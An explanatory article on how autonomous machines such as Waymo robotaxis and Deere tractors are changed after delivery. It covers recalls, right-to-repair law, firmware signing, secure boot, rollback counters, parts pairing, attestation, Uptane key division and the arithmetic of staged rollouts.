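# Changing the behaviour of autonomous machines after delivery: firmware locks, physical override and legal routes

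## Fixed-purpose autonomous machines and the people who can change them

A fixed-purpose autonomous machine is built for one kind of task and senses and acts without a person directing each action. Examples include robotaxis, self-driving tractors, automated insulin pumps, factory robots and robot vacuums. They run software that their owners usually cannot alter, and most stay in use for years. During that time, somebody may need a machine to behave differently because someone has discovered a defect, a part has failed, or the machine is about to hit something.

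A general-purpose AI assistant is much easier to redirect than a robotaxi. A user can ask the assistant for a poem and then a tax calculation, and the same software attempts both. A robotaxi takes a destination from its passenger and drives there. The difference lies in what the software's output controls, rather than in the kind of model inside. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, trained the model in its cars with the help of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company then tuned that model on driving data and connected its output to the driving software, where it can, for example, supply a signal to turn around when a vehicle ahead is on fire. Despite the model's broad training, its output can affect only the car's steering, motor and brakes.

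Anyone who wants to change such a machine therefore needs a key that its software accepts, physical access to it, or legal power over somebody who has either.

### From sensor to brake

Suppose a cyclist swings out around a parked van in front of a robotaxi. Lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, picks up the cyclist's shape. Cameras (29 of them on Waymo's Jaguar cars, according to its website) add colour and detail, and radar adds distance and speed. The onboard computer matches these measurements against a stored map to find the car's exact position, since satellite signals can drop out. Perception software labels the objects around the car, and prediction software computes several paths the cyclist might take. The planning software uses all this to work out a trajectory that keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

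A separate layer of software checks that trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as a backstop that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. The layer is partly AI, so it is more than a short list of fixed rules. The model trained with Gemini is too slow for this work. It supplies hints about unusual scenes, such as what a police officer's hand signals mean at a collision, while faster software controls the car. All of this is Waymo's own account of its design.

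Controllers turn the trajectory, which is still only a set of numbers, into motion. A controller is an embedded computer that runs one part of the machine, such as the brakes or the engine. One controller converts the requested slowing into braking force, another cuts power to the drive motor, and the sensors measure the result as the cycle begins again. Waymo's cars have backups for much of this chain: a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop, a second braking system, and a second steering motor with its own controllers and power supply.

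Firmware is the software stored in a machine's controllers that runs its hardware, but definitions vary. The *firmware* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes some definitions that cover only programs that cannot change while they run, and another that covers any instructions programmed into a device's flash memory. In July 2026 the tractor maker Deere & Company, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and five states filed the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, to settle a lawsuit over who may repair Deere's machines. The order uses an even broader term, "embedded software", which covers both the instructions delivered with the equipment and every later update, patch and fix from Deere.

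### Changing behaviour without new code

Programmers can read the code they write, but much of a robotaxi's driving now comes from learned weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts until the model's outputs fit its examples. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla scrapped its older driving code after its engineers found that "codifying human values was really difficult". It also disputes the common belief that Waymo still depends on handwritten rules. Engineers do not normally edit a weight by hand to make a car brake earlier. Waymo says it trains large models, uses those to train smaller ones that fit the car's computer, tests the result in simulation and sends it out to the fleet. An owner who won the right to read and edit a machine's code might therefore gain little control over behaviour determined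 by the weights.

Settings are values that the manufacturer lets a user or technician adjust, such as a tractor's working speed or a vacuum's cleaning schedule. Adjusting them does not require changing the program.

Changing an autonomous car's map can change how it drives, even if its code stays the same. On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car pulling over in an alley in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision: the pole stood within the road's boundaries and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface; the perception software had given the pole a low damage score; the pole lay in the car's intended path; and nothing else stood nearby that the car would have avoided.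 Adding the missing edge to the map would have removed the first condition without any new code. Waymo updated both the software and the map, and had done so in all 672 affected vehicles by 6 June.

Operating conditions are the places, weather, speeds and times in which an autonomous machine may work. The international standard *Road Vehicles* defines a related engineering term, the operational design domain, as the specific conditions within which a driving system is designed to function. A company can permit a narrower range of conditions than the design allows.

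On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car with nobody aboard detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar all 3,791 affected vehicles from driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

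A restriction of this kind keeps the machine away from the problem but does not correct its faulty response, and the correction can take weeks to follow. After seven cars drove into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and began installing corrected software on 16 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

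### Hashes, key pairs and signatures

A machine that accepts new software needs a way to distinguish the manufacturer's files from anyone else's. The usual tool is a digital signature, which uses a hash and a pair of keys.

A hash is a calculation that condenses a file of any length into a short number, the digest. Changing the file almost certainly changes the digest, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same digest if the algorithm is NIST-approved. A key pair is two linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner may publish. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), only the holder of the private key can produce a signature, but anyone with the public key can verify it. A manufacturer's signing key is the private key it uses to mark software as approved.

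Small numbers are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a tractor's controller is to receive a file that holds just three numbers: 12, 9 and 16. A toy hash adds them up and keeps the remainder after division by 33. The sum is 37, so the digest is 4. The manufacturer's signing key is 7. To sign the file, it raises the digest to the power of 7 and again keeps the remainder after division by 33:

4⁷ = 16,384, remainder 16

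The signature is 16, and the manufacturer sends it along with the file. The controller already holds the public key, which is 3, together with the number 33. It raises the signature to the power of 3:

16³ = 4,096, remainder 4

It then hashes the file and also gets 4, so the check passes. If somebody changes the 16 in the file to 26, the sum becomes 47 and the digest becomes 14, but the signature still gives 4, so the check fails. Producing a signature that fits the altered file requires the secret 7.

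The toy version is easy to cheat. The numbers 13, 8 and 16 have the same digest as the original file, and anyone who knows that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the private key in a minute. Real hashes make it impractical to find another file with the same digest. Real keys of this type run to hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a practical way to factor numbers that large on today's computers.

A valid signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the software is safe or that it works. Signing keeps unsigned files from running only if the manufacturer builds the machine to refuse them, for instance through secure boot, a start-up process that checks each piece of software before it runs. The signing key must also stay secret, because anyone who obtains it can sign as the manufacturer.

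### Five things a person can do to a tractor

*Configuring* a tractor means adjusting the settings that the manufacturer lets users change. A farmer who enters a field boundary or lowers the working speed has configured the machine, and it still behaves as its maker intended.

*Repair* means restoring a machine to its original specification. On a modern tractor this involves software as well as mechanical work. The FTC's list of what Deere must make available to farmers includes clearing fault codes, reprogramming electronic components, and "pairing", which registers a newly fitted electronic part with the machine. Beyond an agreed list of functions, the stipulated order requires Deere to supply whatever a machine needs to run "in fully functional condition in accordance with factory specifications".

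*Modification* means making a machine behave differently from its original specification, for example by raising the engine's power above the factory figure or loading another company's steering software. A repairer may use the same laptop and cable, so the difference between repair and modification is whether the tractor meets that specification afterwards. Because the manufacturer writes the specification, it has considerable influence over what counts as repair. A large enough change can legally count as a substantial modification and bring new duties.

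A *physical override* is a stop, cut-off or manual control that lets a person on the spot interrupt the machine or take over from it. For example, someone can press the stop button on a driverless tractor, or climb in and take the wheel. This does not change the firmware, so the tractor can go back to its old behaviour once the person hands back control.

The word "override" can also refer to part of a repair. A tractor engine with a fault in its exhaust treatment may cut its own power, which farmers call limp mode. In the order, "emissions inducement override" means lifting that restriction after the fault has been repaired. This counts as repair because the tractor then runs as the factory specified. Permanently disabling the exhaust treatment would be modification, even if the farmer noticed no difference in the cab.

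*Withdrawing* a tractor from service means taking it out of use completely, for a season or permanently. The farmer can park it and take out the battery. A manufacturer with a network connection to the tractor may be able to disable it remotely, and a public authority may be able to forbid its use. None of these requires changing how the tractor drives.

### Who holds keys, access and legal power

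The table gives the normal position. Contracts and national laws shift it.

| Actor | Keys and software tools | Physical access | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Holds the signing keys and makes the tools | Little after a sale | Rights in the software; duty to remedy safety defects |
| Owner | Settings only, unless the manufacturer supplies more | Full | May use, sell or retire the machine; repair rights vary by place |
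| Operator (whoever runs the machine day to day) | Settings | Full while at work | What the owner and any permit allow |
| Independent repairer | Only tools that the manufacturer supplies or that others develop | With the owner's consent | Comes from the owner's consent and from repair law |
| Bystander or emergency worker | None | Whatever is within reach at the scene | Bystanders have little; emergency workers have powers at an incident |
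| Regulator | None | Inspection at most | Can seek or order a remedy, or restrict use |
| Court | None | None | Can order any party before it to act or to stop |

One company can appear in several of these rows. Waymo develops the driving system, owns every vehicle named in its recall filings and runs the service. It therefore has no outside owner to notify in a recall, the formal process in which a manufacturer must remedy a safety defect in machines already delivered. Guidance from AVSC, an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety, assumes the same pattern, in which vehicles are managed as a fleet, are not owned by individuals and need no human intervention within their operating domain.

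With tractors, the roles are divided among several parties. Deere makes the machine and the repair software. Dealers, most of them separate businesses that Deere authorises, have the full set of repair tools, and a farmer owns or leases the tractor. The farmer may also be the repairer, since the order's definition of an independent repair provider includes owners who do the work themselves. An unnamed company supplies engines for a limited number of Deere's models, and Deere must seek that company's approval before it can release some repair functions for those engines' controllers.

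A central dispute in the lawsuit was whether control of the tools amounts to power over repair. CBS News' *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* reports that Deere denied any wrongdoing and argued that it could not monopolise repair services it does not itself provide. The court rejected that argument. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the court asked instead whether Deere had the power to control prices or exclude competitors, and it pointed to Deere's exclusive control over who may use the repair software. The court's reasoning fits the machines better than Deere's, because a mechanic with full access to the tractor but not to the software cannot finish some repairs.

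Regulators and courts cannot change a machine's software themselves, so they work through those who can. After the flood incident, NHTSA wrote to Waymo asking it to describe the final remedy, which only Waymo could develop. The FTC's settlement with Deere gains the force of law only when the judge signs it, though Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. According to Ferguson (2026), the FTC's chairman, by the end of 2026 farmers and independent repairers must have the same repair resources as dealers.

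## How a firmware lock works

A firmware lock is any technical measure that stops a machine from accepting or running software that the key holder has not approved. It needs a signature, along with hardware and software that check the signature, act on the result and prevent bypasses.

### Secure boot, stage by stage

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip, and Chromebook laptops contain chips based on it. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes how such a chip starts:

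1. When the power comes on, the processor runs start-up code from read-only memory. Nobody can change this code after manufacture, so the designers keep it simple. The hardware prevents any other code from running yet.
2. The start-up code looks for the next piece of software, which the chip can hold in two versions. It picks the newer one and reads its header, which identifies the public key that should verify it.
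3. It looks for that key among the public keys that the chip's maker wrote into one-time memory, which nobody can erase. If the key is missing, the start fails.
4. It hashes the software and checks the signature against the result. The maker can include a chip's identity number in the hash, which makes the signature valid for that one chip only.
5. If the signature is valid, the chip allows the new software to run and hands over to it. That software checks the next piece in the same way.

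If the newer version fails its signature check, the start-up code tries the older one. If that fails too, the chip does not start.

Some chips save space by storing only a hash of the public key. Espressif's *Secure Boot* describes this method for the company's wireless controllers. The full key comes with the firmware, and the chip accepts the key if its hash matches the stored one.

A firmware lock depends on the first check made at start-up. *Opportunities and Challenges in Securely Reusing and Repurposing Mobile Devices* (Roty, Mühlberg and Determe, 2026) examines the PinePhone, an open-hardware smartphone whose permanent start-up code does not check signatures. The software that loads next can check everything after it, but an attacker who replaces that software also removes its checks.

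Blocking startup is sensible for a parked tractor, though the farmer may lose a day's harvest, but it is dangerous for a brake controller that restarts while the vehicle is moving. An alternative is measured boot. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains that measured boot records a hash of each piece of software and lets startup continue, whereas secure boot halts it. A person or another computer then has to read the record and act on it.

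A signature check over the whole firmware generally takes longer than a car's controllers have to start up, which is typically 50 to 100 milliseconds (Dafoe, Chen and Chen, 2026, *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs*). Engineers have proposed finishing the check in the background, doing it at the previous shutdown, or checking random samples of the firmware. Background checking lets some code run before it is verified, and sampling can miss an alteration for several rounds.

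The available measurements come from Raspberry Pi boards, which are cheap general-purpose computers, rather than from production controllers. In tests by Dafoe and colleagues, preparing a 400 KiB firmware image for sampling took 5.7 seconds, a step that happens once. Producing the proof for a 200 KiB sample then took 40 milliseconds, and verifying it took 32. *PDRIMA* (2025), a system that measures the protected part of a device's software, lengthened that part's start-up from 285 to 376 milliseconds. The extra 91 milliseconds would use up nearly all of a car controller's time allowance.

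A machine that passes every check has started with approved software. An attacker may still exploit a flaw in that software while it is running, and false sensor input can still mislead the machine. For example, a robotaxi with unmodified software may brake for an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road.

### The version counter

If a tractor manufacturer releases version 7 of a controller's firmware to fix a security flaw in version 6, version 6 may still have a valid signature. Anyone who can load it onto a tractor can then bring the flaw back. *A Modular End-to-End Framework for Secure Firmware Updates on Embedded Systems* (2020) lists this as a rollback attack.

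A version counter stops the controller from running older firmware, even if the manufacturer signed it. The counter is a number in protected memory that can go up but never down. Once the tractor is running version 7, the counter stands at 7. If somebody then loads version 6, the signature check passes, but the controller compares 6 with 7 and refuses to run it. Under the rule in Microchip's *Anti-Rollback*, the version must equal or exceed the stored number, so versions 7 and 8 can both start.

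The manufacturer has to raise the counter at the right moment. If the counter went to 8 as soon as version 8 arrived, and version 8 then failed to work, the tractor could not return to version 7. In Espressif's *Rollback and Anti-Rollback*, the stored number rises only after the new firmware has been marked valid. Nordic Semiconductor's *Downgrade protection* notes that counters can also run out, because storage space limits how many times they can rise. The manufacturer of a machine with a long working life may therefore want to raise the counter only for security fixes.

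The counter gives less protection to a machine that has missed some updates. If a tractor is still on version 5 and the latest is version 8, an attacker can offer it version 7, with any flaws that version 8 fixed, and the counter will allow it because 7 is higher than 5. Correctly signed firmware for a different model can also disable a machine, unless the machine checks the model as well as the signature. The counter blocks farmers as well as attackers from going back to an earlier version, even if a farmer wants version 6 because version 7 removed a useful function.

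### Debugging ports, encryption and security modules

A debugging port is a connection on the circuit board that lets engineers read a controller's memory and control its processor during development. *RTFM* (2024) points out that somebody may be able to change or add keys through a port left open after delivery. The wrong person's software would then pass the signature check. Manufacturers therefore lock the port permanently or require authorisation to open it. Locking it does not prevent attacks over a network, and it removes one way for an independent repairer to examine a dead controller.

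Encrypting firmware prevents people from reading it. This protects trade secrets and slows down anyone looking for flaws, but it does not establish who wrote the file. *Attacks on Fitness Trackers Revisited* (2016) found that a Withings tracker did not check where its updates came from, and concluded that encryption would make the firmware harder to study without fixing that problem. It also warned against giving every device the same secret key, since an attacker who extracts the key from one device can attack all of them. Encryption also makes it harder for owners and outside researchers to examine what the manufacturer's software does.

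A hardware security module is a protected part of a chip, often with its own processor and memory, that stores keys and does the calculations that use them. The main processor sends it a request, such as to verify a signature, and receives only the result. An attacker who takes over the main software therefore cannot simply copy the keys. *Automotive HSMs* (Medam and Bruce, 2026) reviews these modules without reporting new measurements. It describes secure boot and basic key storage as the main uses in production cars, and lists several remaining weaknesses. Power consumption can reveal information about a key, a disturbance in the supply voltage can make a chip skip a check, and a bug in the module's own firmware affects everything that relies on the module.

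Chip designers can guard against some of this. Software normally represents "true" and "false" as 1 and 0, so one flipped bit could turn a failed check into a passed one. According to MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, OpenTitan's code uses 1849 and 468 instead and repeats important checks.

Age is harder to guard against because vehicles stay in use for 10 to 20 years, while a module has a fixed number of key slots and circuits built for particular algorithms. Signatures that can withstand quantum computers may need much more space. OpenTitan's start-up code already checks a second, quantum-resistant signature unless the maker has switched the check off.

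### Parts pairing

Parts pairing is software that makes a replacement part work only after an authorised tool has registered it to the machine. The part has an electronic identity, and a controller keeps a list of registered parts. When the machine starts, the controller checks the part's identity against the list. If the part is not registered, the controller may block it, display a warning or switch off some functions. In stronger versions, the part must also prove its identity with a secret key, so copying a serial number from an old part is not enough.

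Pairing makes stolen parts harder to resell and can keep out counterfeits. It can also prompt a technician to calibrate a new camera or radar. But it checks a part's identity, not its condition, so a registered radar with a cracked housing may pass, while a sound second-hand one fails until somebody with the right tool registers it. Pairing therefore gives whoever has that tool the kind of control over repairs that was at issue in the Deere case.

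*Facets of Software Doping* (2018) cites press reports of similar checks in consumer electronics. Dell laptops rejected other companies' batteries, and "error 53" disabled iPhones after third-party repairs until Apple apologised and issued a software update that restored them. Since the update alone was enough, the replacement parts cannot have disabled the phones.

### Remote attestation

Outsiders cannot see the result of secure boot, but remote attestation gives them evidence of what software the machine is running. The machine records hashes of its software as it starts, and a protected key signs them together with a fresh random number from the party requesting the evidence, so nobody can reuse an old report. That party then compares the hashes with a list of approved ones. Documentation for Android, Google's phone operating system, describes this kind of comparison. In some chips, the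 signing key depends on the firmware's hash, so altered firmware gets a different key and cannot sign as the original.

A robotaxi company could use attestation to keep a car with altered software in the depot. Dafoe and colleagues built a version in which the controllers inside a car check one another. When a controller's own check fails, its storage restores the previous good firmware. The altered software is still in working memory, so the controller has to restart. The car's main computer chooses when, because the car might need to stop while its brake controller is restarting. On six Raspberry Pi boards, the individual steps of the mutual check took between 8 and 15 milliseconds, and restoring the old firmware took 1.3 seconds.

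Dafoe and colleagues do not specify how the main computer should decide whether a restart is safe. They assume that the protected part of each processor is secure and consider only malicious software that remains in storage.

An attestation report covers only software, so a machine can produce a clean report while its camera is covered in mud or its satellite position is false. Attestation also gives power to whoever writes the list of accepted hashes. An owner's harmless modification produces an unlisted hash, and a manufacturer could respond by refusing maps or other online services.

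None of these measures protects against a dishonest key holder. In the diesel emissions scandal, which *Facets of Software Doping* cites, Volkswagen's software cleaned the exhaust properly during official tests but much less on the road. That software would have passed signature, version and attestation checks because it came from the manufacturer.

### How locks fail

A leaked signing key does the most damage, especially if the manufacturer uses it for several product lines, which Medam and Bruce list as a common mistake. An attacker who can access the manufacturer's signing system may not need a copy of the key. *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) mentions the ShadowHammer attack, in which attackers distributed tampered firmware with a valid certificate from the computer maker ASUS.

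A leaked key is difficult to replace if it is stored in permanent memory. OpenTitan has room for four keys of each type, and the factory can mark a compromised one as revoked in chips it makes afterwards. This does not protect chips already made, which matters for a tractor that will be in use for another fifteen years.

Nobody can correct mistakes in start-up code that cannot be changed. MacDonald and colleagues used AI agents to search three open-source projects for security chips, and the projects' maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown bugs that affect security. At least 37 of these can be corrected because they are in a later stage of one project's firmware, which can still receive updates. The total includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with some further ability, such as physical access, and a bug could be counted without a demonstrated attack on a real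 device. The figure therefore does not mean that there are 64 ways into machines now in use. In a separate test on 34 known bugs, the best run found 17, so a scan that finds nothing does not show that a chip is free of bugs.

Service tools are another weak point. Workshops need to reprogram controllers, so vehicles include a way to replace firmware. If a controller does not properly verify who is using it, anyone with a similar tool can make the same changes as a workshop. Dafoe and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers could often enable reprogramming of car controllers without proper authentication. A separate signature check on the firmware limits the damage, but it may not cover settings.

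### Who should hold the keys

A firmware lock stops the owner as well as thieves and attackers, because none of them has the signing key. Circumvention law determines whether an owner may lawfully get past the lock. Some existing designs show that it is technically possible for the owner to have a key as well.

The manufacturer usually issues the platform key at the top of a PC's secure boot system, but a custom key can replace it, according to *Securing Network-Booting Linux Systems at the Example of bwLehrpool and bwForCluster NEMO* (2024). The PC then still checks its software, but under the owner's authority. Unlocking a phone, by contrast, often switches the check off. Android's *Device Integrity* at least requires the user to confirm the unlocking physically, which makes it harder to do remotely.

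OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes a chip with separate keys for its maker and its owner. The maker's permanent keys verify the early start-up software, and the owner's keys verify everything after that. The owner's keys change when the chip is sold on. The seller signs a command that unlocks the chip, the buyer creates new keys, and the seller or the maker signs the buyer's public keys. The chip disables the seller's keys only after the buyer's software has started successfully. Neither a thief nor the maker can unlock an owned chip without the seller's key.

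With this design, a lock can distinguish an owner from a thief, but the "owner" is whoever has keys on the chip. A tractor manufacturer could register itself as the owner of every chip before selling the tractors, leaving the farmer with no more control than before. The design also includes a fixed-owner mode, which doesn't allow ownership to be transferred.

A key is also of limited use without technical help. Roty and colleagues replaced the PinePhone's software and soon had a working Linux system. They then tried to restore the protected area that keeps secrets away from the main operating system, but failed because they could not identify the right memory regions and the system kept crashing. This was one team working on one phone, but that phone's documentation is far more open than most. They concluded that secure reuse needs active support from manufacturers, and probably regulation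 to obtain it. That seems right for tractors too.

The main objection to owner-held keys is safety. A badly modified tractor or robotaxi can kill a stranger, whereas the harm from a modified phone falls mostly on its owner. Owners can sign software they cannot test, and a criminal might trick them into signing malicious software.

Supporters of owner keys can reply that a manufacturer's signature does not make software safe either. The Waymo car that drove into floodwater was running Waymo's own software. They can also argue that a stolen owner key endangers only one machine, or one owner's machines, while a stolen manufacturer key can endanger a whole fleet.

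The reply is good on security but weaker on safety, because manufacturers can test software on many vehicles and have a duty to fix safety defects, and few owners could do the same. That justifies strict control over brakes and steering, but it is a poor reason to stop someone from changing how a robot vacuum plans its route.

### Fixed and customisable modules

One possible compromise is to let the manufacturer control the safety-critical firmware modules and the owner choose the rest. The evidence on customisation so far is discouraging. Chen and colleagues examined the update systems of 200 Linux-based devices from 23 vendors and found five previously unknown vulnerabilities. They also classified the update-system vulnerabilities publicly reported from 2020 to 2024 and traced over half to customisation. OpenWrt, an open-source system for routers, gave users wide freedom but had no automatic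 updates or protection against installing old versions. Cisco and TP-Link had both but offered less freedom.

These figures come from devices such as cameras and routers, and an automated method sorted the vulnerabilities. They also do not show that user choice is inherently unsafe. One camera accepted users' scripts but checked them less strictly than it checked the main firmware. The vendor could have offered the same feature with a proper check.

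Chen and colleagues propose a system called IMUP to provide that check. Users select from authorised modules, and the manufacturer's server assembles them. The server uses a chameleon hash, which lets the holder of a secret find different inputs with the same digest. It can therefore swap modules while the device performs only a simple check. Each assembly also requires a large calculation, so forging an image remains difficult even with stolen secrets. The team calculates that an attacker with 95% of the secret keys would still need over 300 times as much computation as the server. In a test with 30,000 customised requests, IMUP cut device downtime by a factor of 5.9 compared with a conventional package manager, which installs modules separately.

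IMUP lets owners choose among the manufacturer's modules but not write their own, so it does not resolve the dispute over keys. It verifies that a combination is authorised and complete, but not that it behaves safely. Twenty optional modules allow more than a million combinations, too many for any manufacturer to road-test.

A fixed module with firm limits would help more. For example, a farmer's own module might request a speed of 20 km/h, and the manufacturer's module would hold the tractor to 12 km/h. This works if the modules exchange only a few simple signals. It would be much harder in a robotaxi, where learned software handles most of the driving. Waymo's separate layer for checking trajectories might serve as the fixed module, but Waymo has tested it with its own planning software, and nobody has shown that it could catch mistakes made by anyone else's planning software.

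## How the manufacturer changes behaviour with a software update

The manufacturer can change a machine's software despite a firmware lock because it holds the signing key. It can send new software over a wireless network (an over-the-air update), through a dealer or on a USB stick. Most of the work happens before any machine receives the file.

### From a reported fault to a signed fix

Suppose several farmers report that a driverless tractor slides when it turns at the end of a row on wet, sloping ground. The manufacturer's engineers first try to reproduce the fault, because otherwise they will not be able to tell whether a fix has worked. They collect logs of speed, steering angle and wheel slip, replay the same conditions in simulation, and then drive a test tractor on a wet slope.

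The manufacturer's engineers find that the tractor turns at up to 12 km/h on any ground. They change the steering controller's firmware to lower the limit to 8 km/h when the wheels slip on a slope. Then they repeat the runs that made the tractor slide and all the older tests, because a change to one function can break another. For example, a tractor that turns more slowly may hold up a second one working behind it. They also run the firmware on a real controller, since its timing can differ from the simulation's.

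Once the tests pass, an authorised employee signs the new firmware, version 8. The tractors in the field are still running version 7.

### The manifest

A controller that receives a firmware file needs to know which machines it is for and where to put it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, has a working group called Software Updates for Internet of Things, or SUIT, that is standardising a way to package this information. The package is a manifest, which Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates*, define as a bundle of metadata about the firmware, where to find it and the devices to which it applies. For the tractor, it might contain the following:

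| Manifest entry | Value for the tractor | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 8 | The controller rejects any number lower than its current one |
| Maker and model identifiers | This maker's steering controller | Keeps the firmware off other controllers |
| Digest | Hash of the version 8 file | Reveals damage or tampering |
| Address | The maker's download server | Lets the controller find the file |
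| Component | The spare memory slot | Says where to store the file |
| Commands | Check, fetch, store, check again | Sets the order of work |

The manifest's commands come from a short list that includes copying data, comparing a digest with an expected value, and running code. Some only test a condition, and others change the machine. A small controller can therefore follow the manifest without much software.

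The controller works through the update in five steps:

1. It verifies the signature on the manifest before reading the rest.
2. It checks that the manifest applies to this machine.
3. It fetches the firmware.
4. It installs the firmware in the spare slot.
5. It hashes the installed firmware and compares the result with the digest in the manifest.

The signature protects the manifest, and the digest in the manifest protects the firmware, so the file can pass through an untrusted server. An attacker who takes over that server can block the update but cannot alter it without the controller detecting the change.

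The working group also separates writing firmware from deploying it. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021) describes an arrangement in which the firmware author cannot start an update directly. The author gives the firmware to the device operator, who decides when to deploy it and tracks which machines have installed it. A robotaxi company may do both jobs, in which case the separation helps only if different employees do them.

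The manifest format is not yet a finished standard. The IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* page lists it in the publication queue, delayed by another document that it cites.

### The spare slot

With two memory slots, the tractor can keep running version 7 from one while it writes version 8 to the other. If the battery dies halfway through, version 7 is still intact. This requires extra memory. Many small controllers can only run firmware from one fixed location, so they have to swap the old and new versions.

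A swap is riskier because an interruption can leave both versions incomplete. Moran and colleagues require that a device be able to resume or repeat an interrupted update. For example, the device can keep a journal of completed steps or hold a small recovery program that only installs firmware.

The steering controller must restart to run version 8, so the tractor should be parked first. After secure boot, version 8 runs a self-test. If it passes, the controller marks it as valid and raises the version counter. If it crashes, the start-up code goes back to version 7. Manufacturers generally avoid updating the start-up code, because a failed update could leave the machine unable to recover.

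Updating several controllers together is harder. If version 8 of the steering firmware needs a matching change to the brake firmware, the tractor should install both or neither. Moran calls this challenging when each processor has its own memory and must upgrade itself.

A successful self-test shows only that the controller starts and communicates. The tractor is parked in a yard during the test, so the manufacturer has to learn from logs and farmers over the following weeks whether the update has stopped it sliding. If the fix has failed, the manufacturer must issue a new update or deliberately restore the old version.

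### Dividing the signing keys

Uptane, an open standard for updating road vehicles, limits the harm from a stolen signing key by splitting the approval of updates between two collections of signed files.

The Image repository holds the firmware and signed information about each file. People control it and don't change it very often. The Director repository is mostly automated. It looks up each vehicle in a database and signs a list of the files the vehicle's controllers should install. The vehicle's main update controller accepts a file only if the signed information from both repositories matches.

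The system is designed so that an attacker must compromise at least two parts of it. The keys on the Director's server are more exposed than the Image repository's because the server has to sign lists all day. A thief who steals them can tell a car to install only firmware that the Image repository has also approved. A thief who steals the Image repository's keys instead can approve malicious firmware, but the Director will not list it for any car.

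A thief who stole only the Director's keys could still withhold a security fix or choose genuine files that do not work together. Uptane therefore recommends that the Image repository's information include a release counter and the hardware models that each file fits, which stops the thief from sending old firmware or firmware for another model. Some small controllers check only the Director's information and rely on the main update controller for the rest, so they have less protection.

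Each repository also has four signing roles:

- *Targets* signs the details of the firmware files, such as their hashes and sizes.
- *Snapshot* signs a list of which versions of those details belong together.
- *Timestamp* signs a short statement of what is newest, with an expiry date, so that an attacker cannot keep presenting last year's list as current.
- *Root* signs the list of keys that vehicles should trust for all four roles, and can revoke a stolen one.

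Root can replace stolen keys, so their theft need not compromise a vehicle permanently. But a vehicle that has been offline for a long time may miss the replacement.

A role can also require several people to sign. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata*, which documents the more general system that Uptane builds on, calls the minimum number of keys the signature threshold. In an example from Repository Service for TUF's *Signing Keys*, five people hold Root keys, and at least two of them must sign.

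To see what this gains, assume that each key has a 1% chance of theft in a year and that the thefts are independent. With a single key, the chance that a thief can sign is 1%. With five keys and a threshold of two, the thief needs at least two:

1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.00098, or about 0.1%

That is a tenfold improvement, even though there are now five keys to steal. The company can also lose three keys and still sign. But if all five people keep their keys in the same office safe, one burglar can steal them all, and the calculation no longer applies.

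Uptane does not cover attacks on the software before anyone signs it. If an attacker alters the code on the manufacturer's build computers, every key holder may approve the altered code without knowing it.

### The arithmetic of a staged release

Even an update made in good faith can have faults, so a manufacturer can release it to a small group of machines, wait for problems, and then extend it to more. The size of the group determines which faults are likely to appear.

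Suppose version 8 has a new fault that appears in 1 tractor in 1,000 during the waiting period. Each tractor then has a 0.999 chance of showing nothing. If the tractors are independent, the chance that all *n* of them show nothing is 0.999ⁿ, and the chance of seeing the fault at least once is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Tractors in the stage | Chance of seeing the fault | Expected number of faulty tractors |
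|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | 3 |

A first stage of 100 tractors will therefore probably miss this fault, but it would almost certainly reveal one that affects 1 tractor in 20, and it puts only 100 machines at risk. As a rule of thumb, to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 machine in N, the manufacturer must update 3N machines. For a fault in 1 machine in 100,000, that is 300,000 machines, many times the 3,791 robotaxis in Waymo's flood recall.

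The formula also assumes that somebody notices and reports the fault. If only half of the affected farmers do, the effective rate is 1 in 2,000, and a stage of 3,000 has a 78% chance of revealing it.

The weakest assumption is independence, which means that one tractor showing the fault doesn't change the chance that another will. Suppose the 3,000 tractors belong to 100 farms with 30 each, and the fault depends on the soil, so that all the tractors on a farm show it or none do. The manufacturer then has only 100 independent tests, and its chance of seeing the fault falls back to 9.5%.

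The first stage of a rollout can miss a fault entirely, however many tractors it includes. For example, a fault that appears only below −10 °C won't show up in Arizona in May. Conversely, if a server failure triggers the fault, every updated tractor may stop in the same minute. A manufacturer should therefore choose early machines from different climates, hardware versions and kinds of work, and wait long enough for unusual conditions to occur. When the update fixes a security flaw, however, waiting leaves the remaining machines exposed.

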